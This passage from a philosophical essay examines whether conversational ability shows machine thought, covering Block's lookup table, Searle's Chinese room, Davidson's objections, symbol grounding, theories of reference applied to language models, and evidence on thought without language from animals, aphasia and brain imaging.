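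Leaving gaps in the table lets it last only slightly longer. Covering half of the possible conversations halves the table's size, but using the saved space to store longer conversations adds just one character. Covering one conversation in a million adds about 20 characters, or 1.2 seconds. These figures assume that judges choose conversations at random. Real judges ask common questions, such as how you are and whether you are human, so a table of popular conversations would last longer against them. It would fail almost at once against an examiner who asked whether Mr Pickwick would mind being compared to a winter's day, unless the programmers had included that example from Turing's paper.

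### An optimised aunt

Copeland defends Turing by arguing that Turing's claim covers only the actual world, where the lookup table can't exist. He and Proudfoot repeat this defence in a 2009 essay that McDermott quotes. But the defence gives no reason to believe the claim, because other unthinking machines might still be possible.

McDermott doesn't see what difference the possible worlds make. He questions Block's other premise, that the table obviously doesn't think. Suppose a program could think and talk like Aunt Bertha. (If no program could think, Block wouldn't need the table, since no machine that passed the test would think anyway.) The program runs in a loop, reading a remark, working out a reply, updating its beliefs and waiting for the next remark.

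Now suppose an optimiser rewrites the program to save time. For each possible first remark, it works out beforehand what the program would reply and believe, and replaces the calculation with the result. It does the same for each possible second remark, and so on through the hour's conversation. Programmers use tools that make such changes on a small scale to speed up ordinary software. Each step leaves the program's behaviour unchanged, and the end result is Block's table, a gigantic list of instructions of the form "if the judge has typed this, type that". McDermott asks at what point the program stopped being intelligent, and finds no plausible one.

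The lack of a sharp boundary doesn't prove much, because we can reduce a heap of sand to a single grain without being able to say when it stopped being a heap. One of McDermott's own rules creates a more serious difficulty. He doesn't allow a table that actors have composed by imagining every conversation, because the judge would then really be talking to the actors, with a delay. But the optimiser can hardly find out what the Bertha program would reply without, in effect, running it on each remark. If the program thinks, it has already thought through every conversation, and the table records the results, much as it would have with actors. McDermott is right that the rewriting rules are mindless, but the program they process isn't.

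His other argument is better. The tree alone doesn't show that a machine is stupid, though some philosophers picture Block's machine as a tree drawn on a chip and find it obvious that such a thing has no understanding. One can draw a tree like this for any program that runs for an hour, including one that reasons in the ordinary way. Numbering 10²²²⁷⁸ nodes takes only about 74,000 bits, so nine kilobytes of memory could record which node the conversation has reached. The hard part is getting from each node to the next, and the tree doesn't show how the machine does that. Block's original machine is a worse candidate for thought because he specifies that it only matches strings.

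If a lookup-table machine is possible and doesn't think, passing the Turing test can't logically guarantee thought. I think both conditions hold, though McDermott has shown that the second needs more argument than Block gave it. This is less of a problem for using the test as practical evidence of thought, because the table would be bigger than the universe and nobody could build it.

### Smaller tricks

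Block suggested a simpler machine. People misread questions, get bored and ramble, so a machine that only had to do as well as most people might get by with a modest number of stored conversations and a "bag of tricks". He had in mind ELIZA, a program that Joseph Weizenbaum wrote in the 1960s to imitate a psychiatrist. It looked for keywords and ranked them. If you typed "My father is afraid of everybody", the word "father" outranked "everybody", and the program might ask what else came to mind when you thought of your father. If it found no keyword, it could return to something you had said earlier. Mark Humphrys (2008), in *How my program passed the Turing Test*, describes a similar program that he put on the Internet in 1989, and attributes its success partly to profanity and "relentless aggression". Abuse helps a program pass as human because an abusive person doesn't have to respond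 to what you say.

Tricks like these work on people who aren't looking for a machine, as Turing's questioner always is.

Block's other suggestion was to restrict the conversation to Basic English, which has 850 words. That still allows about 2 × 10²⁹ strings of ten words. If only one in 10²⁰ made sense, the judge would have about two billion possible remarks at every turn, two million times as many as in the example with 1,000.

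Other shortcuts shrink the table, but they also change what kind of program it is. If the judge says "My name is Pradeep. Remember that", a full table needs a separate branch for every name, while a program that stores the name and inserts it later needs only one. McDermott comments that "one man's tricks are another man's trade". To shrink the table to a buildable size, a programmer would have to add ways of remembering facts, following a topic and recognising the same question in different words. That would be serious research on how conversation works, and calling the result a bag of tricks would be misleading.

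This suggests repairing the definition. In one version that Shieber discusses, a machine is intelligent if it can reply sensibly to anything without a store that grows exponentially with the length of the conversation. Block rightly replies that this concedes psychologism, because it sets a condition on what happens inside the machine. But if Shieber is right, a long enough conversation can show that the machine meets the condition, so accepting psychologism doesn't mean giving up the test.

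Block also doubts that the condition is enough. He imagines a computer that calculates the path of every particle in your body and types whatever your fingers would type. The computation needn't grow exponentially, yet he thinks that when you do philosophy, the computer is only calculating paths. He admits that his argument is incomplete, and Shieber reports that Block has since said it goes too far. The intuition that the machine isn't thinking is weaker than with the table, because the simulation contains something that corresponds to each step in your thinking.

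A machine could pass a conversation test of any length, with little computation, by relaying a person's answers. Block describes a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once, with White against one and Black against the other, and plays brilliantly without any skill by copying each one's moves into the other game. Shieber points out that a program could do the same by acting as the judge in a second test, asking the human player there the questions it receives and passing on the answers. No questioning could expose it, because the answers are a person's. Somebody has to check that the machine isn't connected to anyone, so even people who judge thought by behaviour need to know something about where the replies come from.

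Language models have no such helper, and they are far too small to store a reply for every possible conversation. By Shieber's way of counting, a table made of a trillion 16-bit numbers would cover about nine words from the judge. Language models can converse for hours, so they must be using a method that needs less storage than looking up whole conversations, even if they have memorised many sentences.

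## Could a machine use words well and mean nothing by them?

A machine that works out its replies, instead of looking them up, might still not understand them. The lookup-table machine seems unthinking because it is so crude, but John Searle argued that even a sophisticated program would not understand words, because it deals only with their shapes and not with what they mean.

### The Chinese room

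Searle's *Minds, brains, and programs* (1980) responded to a program from Yale that answered questions about short stories. In one kind of story, a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burnt, and he storms out without paying. The program could answer that the man didn't eat the hamburger, although the story doesn't say so. Some researchers held that such a program literally understood the story.

Searle, who knew no Chinese, imagines himself locked in a room with baskets of Chinese symbols and a rule book in English. People outside pass in slips of Chinese writing, and the rule book tells him which symbols to pass back, identifying them only by shape. The slips are questions and the rule book is a program for answering them, but nobody tells him this. One slip might ask what his favourite colour is, and he might send back symbols meaning that it is blue but that he also likes green. If the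 program is good enough, his replies are indistinguishable from a native speaker's, but he still doesn't understand a word of them.

One can set out the argument like this:

1. If running the right program is enough for understanding Chinese, then wherever that program is running, something understands Chinese.
2. Searle could run any such program by hand without coming to understand Chinese.
3. If Searle doesn't understand Chinese, then nothing else in the room does.
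4. So running a program isn't enough for understanding Chinese, whatever the program.

Searle (1990) later put the point more generally in *Is the brain's mind a computer program?* Programs handle symbols purely by their form, whereas thoughts have content, meaning they are about things. The Chinese room is meant to support his premise that form alone doesn't supply content. He concludes that running a program can't be enough for having a mind.

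Searle denied only that having the right program could make a thing think. He accepted that machines can think, since he regarded brains as machines that do. He also allowed that something made of other materials might think, if it had the brain's power to produce understanding.

### The whole room, a robot and a brain

The most common reply is that Searle is only one part of the room, and that the whole system, including the rule book, the baskets and his notes, understands Chinese even though he doesn't. This contradicts premise 3, that if Searle doesn't understand Chinese, nothing else in the room does.

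Searle answers that he could memorise the rule book, do all the work in his head and leave the room. He would then contain the entire system and still understand no Chinese. He concludes that the system can't understand it either, because the system is now part of him. That doesn't follow, because a part of a person can do things that the person can't. Jack Copeland's example, reported in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*, is that part of the brain solves the equations we need to catch a cricket ball, though few of us could solve them ourselves. David Cole adds that if someone asked in Chinese "How tall are you?", the answer wouldn't give Searle's height. Searle's memories and opinions play no part in the replies, so if anyone understands the questions, we shouldn't expect it to be him.

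Searle's better answer is that the only reason anyone has given to believe in this second understander is that the room produces the right answers, and whether right answers show understanding is the question in dispute. So the systems reply shows only that Searle's ignorance of Chinese doesn't settle whether the room understands it.

The picture of a man with slips of paper may also mislead us about scale. A language model that uses all of its trillion adjustable numbers does about a trillion multiplications to produce each short piece of text. Searle, doing one a second without sleep, would need about 32,000 years per piece. The scale doesn't affect the logic of his argument, but our sense that nothing in the room could understand comes from imagining something far simpler than the program we are supposed to judge.

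Another reply is to put the computer inside a robot, with a television camera to see with and arms to hammer nails, so that it could connect the word "hamburger" with hamburgers. Its defenders deny none of the numbered premises. They accept that a program isn't enough, but hold that a program with the right links to the world would be. Searle remarks that this already gives up the view he was attacking. He then imagines himself inside the robot, where the camera's signals reach him as more symbols and the symbols he sends out move the arms. He knows none of this, and he still understands nothing. The philosopher Jerry Fodor objected that a man shuffling paper in a robot's head is the wrong kind of link between a machine and the world, so his failure to understand doesn't show that every link would fail.

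A third group of critics proposed a program that copies the firing of every neuron in a Chinese speaker's brain. Searle replaces the neurons with water pipes and has the man open and close valves according to the rule book. He thinks it obvious that neither the man nor the pipes understand Chinese, and says that the simulation copies the pattern of the firings but not the brain's power to produce understanding. Anyone who holds that the man and the pipes together understand Chinese is again denying premise 3, at least for this program. Intuition is harder to trust here, because a giant walking among the neurons of a real Chinese speaker wouldn't see any understanding either.

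Paul and Patricia Churchland, two philosophers who draw heavily on neuroscience, agreed with Searle about the room as he described it but thought that a network modelled on the brain might be different. This matters for language models, which are neural networks. Searle replied by imagining a gym full of people who speak no Chinese, each doing the job of one part of the network. One person could do all their work alone, a step at a time, so he thought the original argument covered networks too. The Churchlands pointed out that no single neuron understands English, although a whole brain does.

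They also compared Searle to someone who waves a magnet in a dark room, sees no light, and concludes that light can't be electromagnetic waves. Searle answered that light has a physical explanation, whereas symbols as such have no physical powers and no fixed meaning. In the room, he could decide that the symbols stood for chess moves, while someone looking in at the window could read them as stock market predictions. A few symbols on a slip of paper can be reinterpreted this way, but it is much less clear that anyone could read years of sensible Chinese conversation as sensible chess, because every later symbol would have to fit as well.

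Searle's argument weakens the language test less than it may seem to. He was attacking the idea that the right program guarantees understanding, and he granted that if a robot behaved like a person over a wide enough range, it would be "rational and indeed irresistible" to credit it with a mind until we learned more. He thought we should stop doing so once we learned that it was running a program, because we could then explain its behaviour without supposing that it had a mind. But, as with chess, knowing how something works isn't by itself a reason to deny that it thinks. Searle can say that we know from our own case that brains produce understanding, but while that is a good reason to credit other people with understanding, it isn't a reason to deny it to everything else.

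### Dogs and cogs

In "Turing's Test" (1990), Donald Davidson accepts that meaningful speech is enough to show thought, but he objects that a questioner who sees only typed messages can't tell whether the machine means anything by them.

He simplifies the game by removing the human rival, since a thing might think and still be easy to tell from a person. The questioner now faces one hidden object, which gives apt answers in good English. This can't be an accident, so thought must be responsible for the answers at some stage, but it may be a programmer's thought. Somebody who knows what dogs are could have made the machine connect the word "dog" with other words, such as "bark" and "lead", without connecting it with dogs. The answers would then have a meaning, much as the words in a letter do, but the machine wouldn't mean anything by them.

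When we don't know a stranger's language and have no translator, we learn it by noticing what the stranger is responding to. Davidson wants the questioner to be able to do the same with the machine. They must share a world in which the questioner can see a thing, see that the machine is responding to it, and see how the machine's words change when the thing does. So the machine's body matters, though the machine doesn't need human sense organs, since blind people perceive many of the same things as sighted people.

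Even this isn't enough for Davidson, because what a word means also depends on how the speaker learned it. He imagines a man who says "That's a dog" whenever he sees a dog, but who learned the word from creatures called cogs, which look exactly like dogs. The man's word "dog" means cog, so he is wrong when he calls a dog a "dog", although nothing he does now would reveal this. A computer might have a camera and a program that makes it say "That's a dog" at the right moments without ever having encountered a dog or a cog. Davidson sees no reason to think it means anything at all. We can usually take a person's history for granted because people learn to talk in much the same way. With a machine, we have to find out its history or observe it long enough for it to acquire one.

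Searle and Davidson object to Turing's test for nearly opposite reasons. Searle thinks the wrong kind of thing goes on inside the machine, while Davidson thinks the questioner needs to see more of what goes on outside it.

Kuczynski (2005), in *Davidson on Turing*, accepts that some concepts require a link to the thing they are about. A robot that came together by chance in a sandstorm couldn't mean Plato by "Plato", because nothing would connect it with him. But he denies that it therefore couldn't think. A brain kept alive in a vat since birth would have no thoughts about Socrates, yet it could dream, and an exact copy of Einstein's brain in a vat would not be stupid. Such a brain could understand what a leg is, because a leg is whatever serves a certain function for a creature, and it would be as good at mathematics as anyone.

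This is a strong objection to the claim that all thought requires a history of dealings with things, but a weaker defence of the typed test, because Kuczynski's examples are mostly brains, which we already believe can think. Davidson could ask how we would know that an unfamiliar machine is like the brain in the vat rather than the programmed camera. Kuczynski doesn't claim to know, and he leaves open whether Turing's machine thinks. But his point about mathematics suggests that missing links to the world matter much less for some subjects than for others.

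Davidson's programmer knows what the words mean and supplies the links between them. Nobody writes those links by hand for a language model, and the programmer's closest counterpart is the millions of people who wrote the training text. Akoğlan's *Dil, Düşünce ve Turing* (2024), a Turkish study of Davidson's objection, concludes that sophisticated language models challenge the objection but don't overcome it, because for Davidson thought is essentially social and belongs only to creatures that communicate with one another in a common world.

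### The dictionary and the octopus

Suppose you tried to learn Chinese as your first language from a Chinese dictionary written entirely in Chinese. Each definition would lead only to more definitions. Stevan Harnad used this example in 1990 to explain what he called the symbol grounding problem. According to *Not Cheating on the Turing Test* (2022), he concluded that symbols can't all get their meaning from other symbols. Some must get it from their relation to things outside the system, or the meaning will exist only for the people who read the symbols, as it does with the words in a book. (Grounding is this connection between words and the things they are about.)

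Not every word has to be tied directly to things. If you can recognise horses and stripes, someone can teach you "zebra" by telling you that it is a striped horse. But some words do have to be tied to things directly, so Harnad agrees with Searle that a purely verbal test isn't enough, though he sides with the robot reply on what is missing. In *Codes, communication and cognition* (2019), he says that the candidate has to be a robot that can identify and handle the things it talks about as we do. *Language Writ Large* (2024), much of it a dialogue between Harnad and GPT-4, discusses Helen Keller, who lost her sight and hearing as a small child and learned words largely through touch. Her case shows that grounding doesn't depend on any particular sense.

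The linguists Bender and Koller raised the same worry about language models in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020). They define meaning as the relation between an expression and what a speaker intends to communicate by it, and understanding as working out the intention from the expression. They argue that a system trained only on text can't learn this relation, because the intentions aren't in the text.

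In their best-known example, two English speakers, A and B, live alone on separate islands and send each other messages through an undersea cable. An octopus that knows no English but is good at statistics taps the cable and learns to predict how B will answer A. One day it cuts the cable and answers in B's place. It can manage small talk, which only has to be coherent. When A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult and asks how B's attempt went, the octopus doesn't know what "rope" or "coconut" refers to, so it sends something B used to say about similar messages, such as "Cool idea, great job!" A may be satisfied, but only because A supplies the meaning. Then a bear attacks A, who asks for help making a weapon from a couple of sticks, and the octopus has nothing useful to say.

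Unlike Searle, who supposes that the room's replies are perfect and asks whether they show understanding, Bender and Koller predict that a machine that learns only from text would fail a sufficiently sensitive test. They gave a version of the bear question to GPT-2, a language model from 2019, and got the reply, "You're not going to get away with this!"

A current model will give sensible advice to A about both the sticks and the bear. The octopus had read the messages of two people, while a language model has read what thousands of people have written about bears, knots and spears, which gets it much further than the example suggests. Bender and Koller can reply that their argument concerned systems trained only to predict text, and that today's models also learn from people's ratings and from checks on their answers. That is a fair defence of the principle, but then the argument no longer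 applies directly to the machines people talk to. Their narrower point, that good advice about coconuts doesn't show that the adviser could pick one out, is still plausible.

### Meaning without pointing

Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, deny that a word's meaning is mainly the thing it refers to. "Justice" and "wit" don't refer to anything we could point at. "Postage stamp" does, but we could recognise stamps made of clear glass, stamps bigger than a house, or stamps that ants made from scent, so no set of examples determines what we mean. Roughly, something is a stamp if you pay for it and attach it to a letter so that somebody will deliver the letter. On this view, which philosophers call conceptual role theory, the concept gets its content from its relations to payment, letters and delivery. Similarly, in physics, "force equals mass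 times acceleration" relates three concepts, and most people who understand it could say little about what mass ultimately is.

If they are right, a model can learn much more from text than the octopus story implies, because people's concepts shaped the text. Piantadosi and Hill compare this to working out a theory of gravity from the movements of the moon. They cite evidence that models trained on text do recover such relations. One model's internal representations of colour words were arranged much like the colours themselves, with words for similar colours close together. In another experiment, a few examples linking words to things were enough for a model to line up the rest of its concepts correctly. Programs have also learned to translate between two languages by matching the overall pattern of relations among the words in each, without being given any pairs of matching words.

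If every symbol has to keep its relations to thousands of others, few readings will fit, which bears on Searle's remark that he could read the symbols as chess moves.

But reference can't depend only on relations between concepts. Hilary Putnam imagined a planet exactly like ours except that the liquid in its rivers, though it looks and tastes like water, is a different chemical. Before anyone knew chemistry, people on both planets would have connected the word "water" with rain, thirst and washing in the same way, yet they would have been talking about different liquids. Piantadosi and Hill can accept this, because they treat reference as one part of a word's role, important for some words and not for others. On their view, the octopus lacks part of the meaning of "coconut" but not all of it, much as people had a concept of water before they knew that it was H₂O.

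### Borrowed words

Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, draw a different lesson from Putnam's planet. If the difference between the two words doesn't lie in what speakers know or can do, it must lie in their history. They compare ants that happen to trace "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete" in the sand with a student, Luke, who texts the same sentence. Luke has read only one sentence about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano, and it wrongly credited him with Kurt Gödel's proof. Even so, Luke has said something false about Peano, while the ants have said nothing. When Luke uses the name, it refers to Peano because he picked it up from people whose use of it goes back, through others, to Peano himself.

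A language model that reads the same sentence seems in much the same position as Luke. Its training text consists of words that already have a history of referring to things, though Bender and Koller suppose it is bare form. Mandelkern and Linzen don't claim to have shown that a model's words refer. They say this depends on whether the model belongs to a community of speakers in the relevant sense, which may require an intention, perhaps only implicit, to use words as the community does.

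According to *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025), Saul Kripke, one of the founders of the historical theory of reference, held that you can borrow a name only if you intend to use it as the people you got it from do. A machine without intentions couldn't meet this condition. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) notes that Putnam set a similar condition, and whether models could meet it remains controversial. Mandelkern and Linzen reply that we shouldn't ask more of a model than of a small child, who uses names successfully without any clear idea of a community of speakers.

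They end with Izzy, who has lived in a sensory deprivation chamber since birth and knows the world only through text on a screen. If Izzy learned to write "Get me out of here!", most of us would take him to mean it. The example is persuasive, but perhaps because we know that Izzy is human and has human wants. We might not react the same way to a language model's words, even if they had exactly the same history.

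Davidson thought that somebody's knowledge of dogs had probably played a role in the history of a computer that says "That's a dog", but he doubted that this was enough for the computer itself to mean dog. He agrees with Mandelkern and Linzen that meaning depends on history, but they disagree about whether speakers must have had dealings with the things they talk about or can rely on other people's dealings with them. We all rely on other people when we use the name "Peano", and many of us rely on them for the difference between an elm and a beech. Harnad's dictionary example suggests that nobody could rely on others for every word at once.

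Mandelkern and Linzen also distinguish between what a word refers to and what a speaker refers to. The name "Peano" in a printed book refers to Peano, though the book doesn't think. So even if a model's words refer, that is weak evidence that the model thinks. Piantadosi and Hill's claim bears more directly on thinking because it concerns how the machine's internal states relate to one another. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a 2022 survey in which about half of the researchers in language processing agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in a non-trivial sense.

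### Machines that see and act

Many language models now also train on pictures, and can pick out a coconut in a photograph of a beach, which the octopus couldn't do. This also gives the questioner some of what Davidson asked for. The questioner and the model can look at the same photograph, and the questioner can paint out the dog and see whether the answer changes. The model's history is better too, because the photographs it learned from were mostly of dogs and not of cogs, though its only contact with dogs is through pictures that other people took.

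Tools provide a different kind of contact. Bender and Koller imagined a system that learns the programming language Java by reading every available program without ever seeing one run. They took a program's meaning to be the output it produces from each input, and argued that the system couldn't learn this from code alone. Today's models write programs, run them, read the results and correct their mistakes, both in training and in use. For programs at least, they have direct contact with what their symbols are about. A questioner can watch the same program run, so the two also share this small world in Davidson's sense.

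Robots extend the contact to ordinary objects. In March 2025 Google DeepMind presented Gemini Robotics, which adds movement to a language model so that people can direct a robot in everyday words. In one demonstration, a researcher told a robot to slam-dunk a toy basketball. The robot hadn't handled the ball or the hoop in training, but it picked up the ball and put it through the hoop. The model had presumably learned what a slam dunk is from text and pictures, and used that to guide the robot's arm. It is hard to see how this could have worked if the model had learned only which words go with "slam dunk". Still, this was one demonstration by the model's developer, and robots remain far from the full range of human abilities that Harnad's test requires.

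The computer scientist Ellie Pavlick argues that whether models have what grounding is supposed to provide should be settled empirically, by studying their internal representations. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the relations among concepts in models trained on text resemble those in models trained on images or sound, and in recordings of brain activity. It concludes that text alone can give a model something close to sensory grounding. That fits the experiment in which a few examples were enough to match a model's words to things. But a map can match a city's layout perfectly without identifying the city. The resemblance explains why a model needs so few links to the world, but doesn't show that it needs none.

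None of this would have persuaded Searle, who died in 2025. He thought a camera would only send more symbols into the room, and he would have said the same of a robot's sense of touch. His argument doesn't become weaker as machines improve, but this is because no ability a programmed machine could acquire would count against it. A machine can meet Davidson's requirements in part, and people can check whether it does. The machine's history is the hardest to check, because the companies that build the leading models publish little about their training data. A questioner can now show a machine a dog and still not know how it learned the word.

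## Can there be thought without language, or language without thought?

Davidson doubted that a machine could mean anything by "dog" without a history of dealings with dogs. He also thought that nothing can think unless it can understand what somebody else says. If he is right, thought requires language, and we can rule out thought in a chess program or an octopus without examining it further. Turing claimed only that good conversation is sufficient for thinking, so his claim is compatible with animals thinking without words. Language without thought would be a problem for his claim, because a machine might then converse well and still not think.

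### The dog and the squirrel

Davidson borrowed an example from the American philosopher Norman Malcolm, replacing Malcolm's cat with a squirrel. A dog chases the squirrel through the woods and then barks up the wrong tree. It is natural to say that the dog believes the squirrel is in that tree. In "Thought and Talk" (1975), Davidson argued that only a creature that interprets the speech of others can have thoughts, so the dog can't literally believe this. He didn't mean that thinking is silent talking, or that we can think only what we have words for. One can set out his argument in four steps:

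1. A creature that has thoughts of any kind must have beliefs.
2. A creature that has beliefs must understand that a belief can be mistaken.
3. A creature can come to understand this only by interpreting what others say.
4. So a creature that can't interpret speech has no thoughts.

Step 1 is the least controversial. To be glad that a gun is loaded, or to remember that it is, you have to believe that it is. Even wondering whether it is loaded requires a background of other beliefs, and Davidson said the same of playing chess.

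Step 3 depends on how we make sense of other people's words. Suppose somebody says "It's raining" while the sun shines. Either the speaker is wrong about the weather or you have misunderstood the words. Which sentences people accept as true depends on both what the sentences mean and what the people believe, and you can't observe either directly. You have to assume that they are right about most things, since otherwise you could never work out what any of their words meant. Then you can explain the occasional sentence that doesn't fit as a mistake. Davidson claims that the idea of belief gets its sense from its role in this kind of interpretation, because belief accounts for the gap between what is true and what somebody takes to be true.

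He offers less support for step 2. He says nobody can have a belief without understanding the possibility of being mistaken, which nearly restates the step.

Davidson also points out how little we can say about what a dog thinks. We say it knows that its master is home. If its master is Mr Smith, the president of the bank, does the dog know that Mr Smith is home, or that the president of the bank is? Nobody knows how to settle this for an animal that can't talk. Davidson admits that these considerations will be "less persuasive to dog lovers than to others" and that they aren't an argument.

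The obvious objection to the view that thought requires language is that we explain and predict what dogs do by crediting them with beliefs and desires, and this works. Davidson replies in "Rational Animals" (1982) that it would also work for a heat-seeking missile. An observer who knew nothing about missiles might suppose that the missile wanted to destroy an aeroplane and believed that turning left would help. The observer would predict its movements well but explain them wrongly. Davidson grants that dogs behave much more like us than missiles do, and that we often have no better way of explaining what dogs do.

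José Luis Bermúdez, in *Thinking Without Words* (2003), accepts something like step 3 and rejects step 2. He holds that animals and infants can have thoughts about the world, which we can identify by asking what they want and what would have to be true for their actions to get it. An antelope at a water hole doesn't need the word "not" to reason about a lion. It can treat the lion being there and the lion being elsewhere as states that exclude each other, so a sign of one counts against the other. But he thinks that thinking about thoughts does require language. To examine a belief and ask whether it follows from another, you have to keep it fixed in mind, and a sentence lets you do that. On this view, the dog can be wrong about the squirrel without having the concept of a mistaken belief.

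This position seems more natural, since children make grammatical mistakes long before they have the idea of grammar. Davidson could reply that other speakers set the standard a child's sentence fails to meet, while nobody sets one for the dog, so its mistake exists only in our description of what it did. But the dog's own aim seems to supply a standard, because it wants the squirrel and won't get it by barking at that tree.

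### Startled or surprised

In "Rational Animals", Davidson suggested that a creature can think if and only if it can be surprised. If you believe there is a coin in your pocket and find the pocket empty, you lose the belief and also notice that it was false, so you have a belief about a belief. A creature that couldn't have beliefs about its beliefs might be startled, but it wouldn't be surprised.

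In *Davidson on Believers* (2015), the philosopher Adina Roskies argues that infants and animals meet this condition because they can be surprised without having language. Her main example is an experiment that Karen Wynn published in 1992. Wynn showed five-month-old infants a toy and put it behind a screen, then did the same with a second toy. When the screen dropped, the infants looked longer if there was only one toy than if there were two. Monkeys and apes, which never learn to talk, also look longer when something violates their expectations.

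Davidson could say that these infants were only startled. The program that learned to tell wolves from huskies also registered a mismatch between its answer and the right one and adjusted its weights, but nobody would say it realised it had been wrong. Roskies thinks it is enough if the infant compares what it expected with what it sees and trusts what it sees. A fairly simple program could do that too, so meeting her standard does not seem enough to show that infants grasp the possibility of error.

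Psychologists use a more demanding standard for having the idea of belief. In one test, a doll puts a marble in a basket and leaves, another doll moves the marble to a box, and the child has to say where the first doll will look for it. Most children under about four choose the box. Yet a child of two or three will say "I think the ball is under the bed", and Roskies argues that we can't seriously deny that such a child has beliefs. So if having the idea of belief means passing this test, step 2 is false.

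Some researchers think much younger children understand false beliefs when the test doesn't depend on words. In 2005, Kristine Onishi and Renée Baillargeon showed fifteen-month-olds a person hiding a toy, which then moved without her seeing. The infants looked longer when she reached for the toy's real location than when she reached for the place where she had left it. If they expected her to act on a false belief, then step 3 fails, because children of that age have hardly any language. But several later attempts to repeat infant findings of this type have failed, so this is weaker evidence than the conversations of three-year-olds.

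Among animals, chimpanzees provide the evidence closest to Davidson's point about error. University of St Andrews' *Chimpanzees Rationally Revise Their Beliefs* (2025) describes experiments at a sanctuary in Uganda in which researchers gave each chimpanzee evidence that one box contained food, then evidence for a second box. The evidence was either weak, such as the rattle of a shaken box, or strong, such as a look inside. Schleihauf, Sanford and colleagues (2025), in *Chimpanzees rationally revise their beliefs*, report that the chimpanzees kept to their first choice when the new evidence was weaker and changed their minds when it was stronger. They were therefore neither simply following the latest clue nor sticking to their first choice regardless of the evidence.

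A sceptic can still say that the sight of food attracts a chimpanzee more strongly than a rattle does, much as a hotter engine attracts a missile. To test for something more reflective, the researchers also gave the chimpanzees evidence about the evidence, of the kind that would lead a person to realise a pebble could have made the rattle. They conclude that chimpanzees represent conflicting evidence explicitly and weigh it. If they are right, chimpanzees do most of what Davidson meant by understanding that one could be mistaken. He could insist that something is still missing, but it would be hard to name anything other than language itself.

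Davidson can also be read as making the more modest claim that we can never confirm that a creature without language thinks. The chimpanzee experiments weaken that claim too, because each one made some explanation that doesn't involve thought less likely. So the language test probably does miss some thinkers, and programs that only play chess or recognise pictures shouldn't be dismissed for lacking language, though their narrowness may still count against them.

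### Losing words and keeping reason

Aphasia is a loss of language caused by brain damage, usually a stroke. In severe cases a person can barely produce or understand a sentence. In 2005, Rosemary Varley and colleagues reported on people whose aphasia was so severe that they couldn't reliably use word order to tell "The lion killed the man" from "The man killed the lion". The same people could do subtraction, where order also matters, including both 5 minus 2 and 2 minus 5. They could also solve problems with brackets, where the inner part has to come first, although they couldn't handle the corresponding structure in sentences.

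In an earlier study, Varley and Michael Siegal described a man with severe aphasia who could work out the causes of events and pass tests like the one with the marble. Other people with aphasia can compose music, solve logic puzzles and play chess.

Such cases count against the idea that adults reason in the words of their language. They don't refute Davidson, because these people learned to interpret speech as children and may have gained their idea of error that way. Deaf people who grow up without a sign language are a better test of his view. Susan Schaller wrote a book about one such man, whom she called Ildefonso. He had reached adulthood without learning that things have names, but he had worked for a living and found his way in a foreign country. A follower of Davidson could say that Ildefonso must have interpreted other people's gestures, and that this is near enough to interpreting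 speech. But then something much less than language is enough for thought, which is close to Roskies's view. She sees no reason why two creatures would need words, rather than some other joint activity, to learn that they share a world.

Some people with aphasia do reason badly. In 2005 Juliana Baldo and colleagues found that patients with worse language also tended to do worse on a card-sorting task, in which they had to work out the rule from being told "right" or "wrong". This might be because we talk ourselves through such problems, or because a large stroke often damages neighbouring brain areas that support different abilities. A single patient who reasons well with hardly any language is therefore better evidence about whether reasoning needs language than a correlation across many patients. Such a case shows that a person can reason without working language, even if language helps.

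Brain imaging is a second source of evidence. Evelina Fedorenko and colleagues find each volunteer's language areas by having them read sentences and strings of made-up words in a scanner. The areas that respond more to the sentences lie mostly in the left frontal and temporal lobes. These areas respond very little when the same person does other tasks, such as adding numbers or remembering locations. Earlier studies often found overlap between language and arithmetic, partly because they averaged over many people. Language areas lie in slightly different places in different people, so averaging blurred them together with neighbouring areas.

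Related studies have looked at more abstract thought. Martin Monti and colleagues compared inferences that depend on words like "if" and "or" with ones that depend on grammar, such as recognising that "Ann gave Bob the book" means the same as "Bob was given the book by Ann". The logical inferences relied mainly on brain areas outside the language system. Marie Amalric and Stanislas Dehaene scanned professional mathematicians while they judged whether statements were true. Mathematical statements, even about geometry or algebra, mostly engaged different brain areas from statements about history or geography.

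Fedorenko, Steven Piantadosi and Edward Gibson reviewed this evidence in *Nature* in 2024. They concluded that language is mainly a tool for communication and that complex thought doesn't require it, though language has transformed human culture by letting people pass on what they know.

The evidence from aphasia has limits. *The Quo Vadis of the Relationship between Language and Large Language Models* (2023) objects that two abilities can use different brain mechanisms without having developed separately in a person's life. A child who learns to count, argue and plan by talking might end up with reasoning that no longer needs words. Language may also shape kinds of thinking that the tests used with aphasia don't cover. Anna Ivanova and colleagues found in 2021 that adults' language areas also respond when they judge whether a pictured event is plausible, though less than they do to sentences.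 However, people with severe aphasia did well on the picture task, so the language areas seem to take part without being necessary.

### Good talk and good thinking

Aphasia shows that thought can continue without much language, so it is mainly evidence against Davidson. Good conversation with no thought behind it would count against the language test. People with Williams syndrome, a rare genetic condition, come closest to this. Many of them talk fluently and sociably, with a rich vocabulary, but have great difficulty with arithmetic and copying patterns, which shows that verbal skill and other mental abilities can differ widely in one person. But they have plans and opinions and plainly think, so they aren't examples of language without thought.

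The stronger case comes from machines. In *Dissociating language and thought in large language models*, Mahowald, Ivanova and colleagues (2023) distinguish two kinds of language competence. Formal competence is knowledge of a language's rules and patterns, including spelling, grammar and how words combine. Functional competence is the ability to understand and use language in the world, which also draws on reasoning, knowledge of situations and a sense of what other people intend.

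Suppose you tell a machine that you had six eggs, used two in a cake and dropped half of the rest, and ask how many are left. The reply "You have three eggs left" shows formal competence because it is a grammatical English sentence. Finding the right answer, two, takes functional competence, because the grammar of the question doesn't provide it.

In people, fluent speech and thought normally come together, so we easily infer one from the other. Mahowald and colleagues call it a fallacy to conclude that whatever is good at language must be good at thinking. They also warn against concluding from a model's bad reasoning that it hasn't learned the language. They judged that the models of the time had surprisingly strong formal competence but were uneven at functional tasks, which often required special training or the help of other programs.

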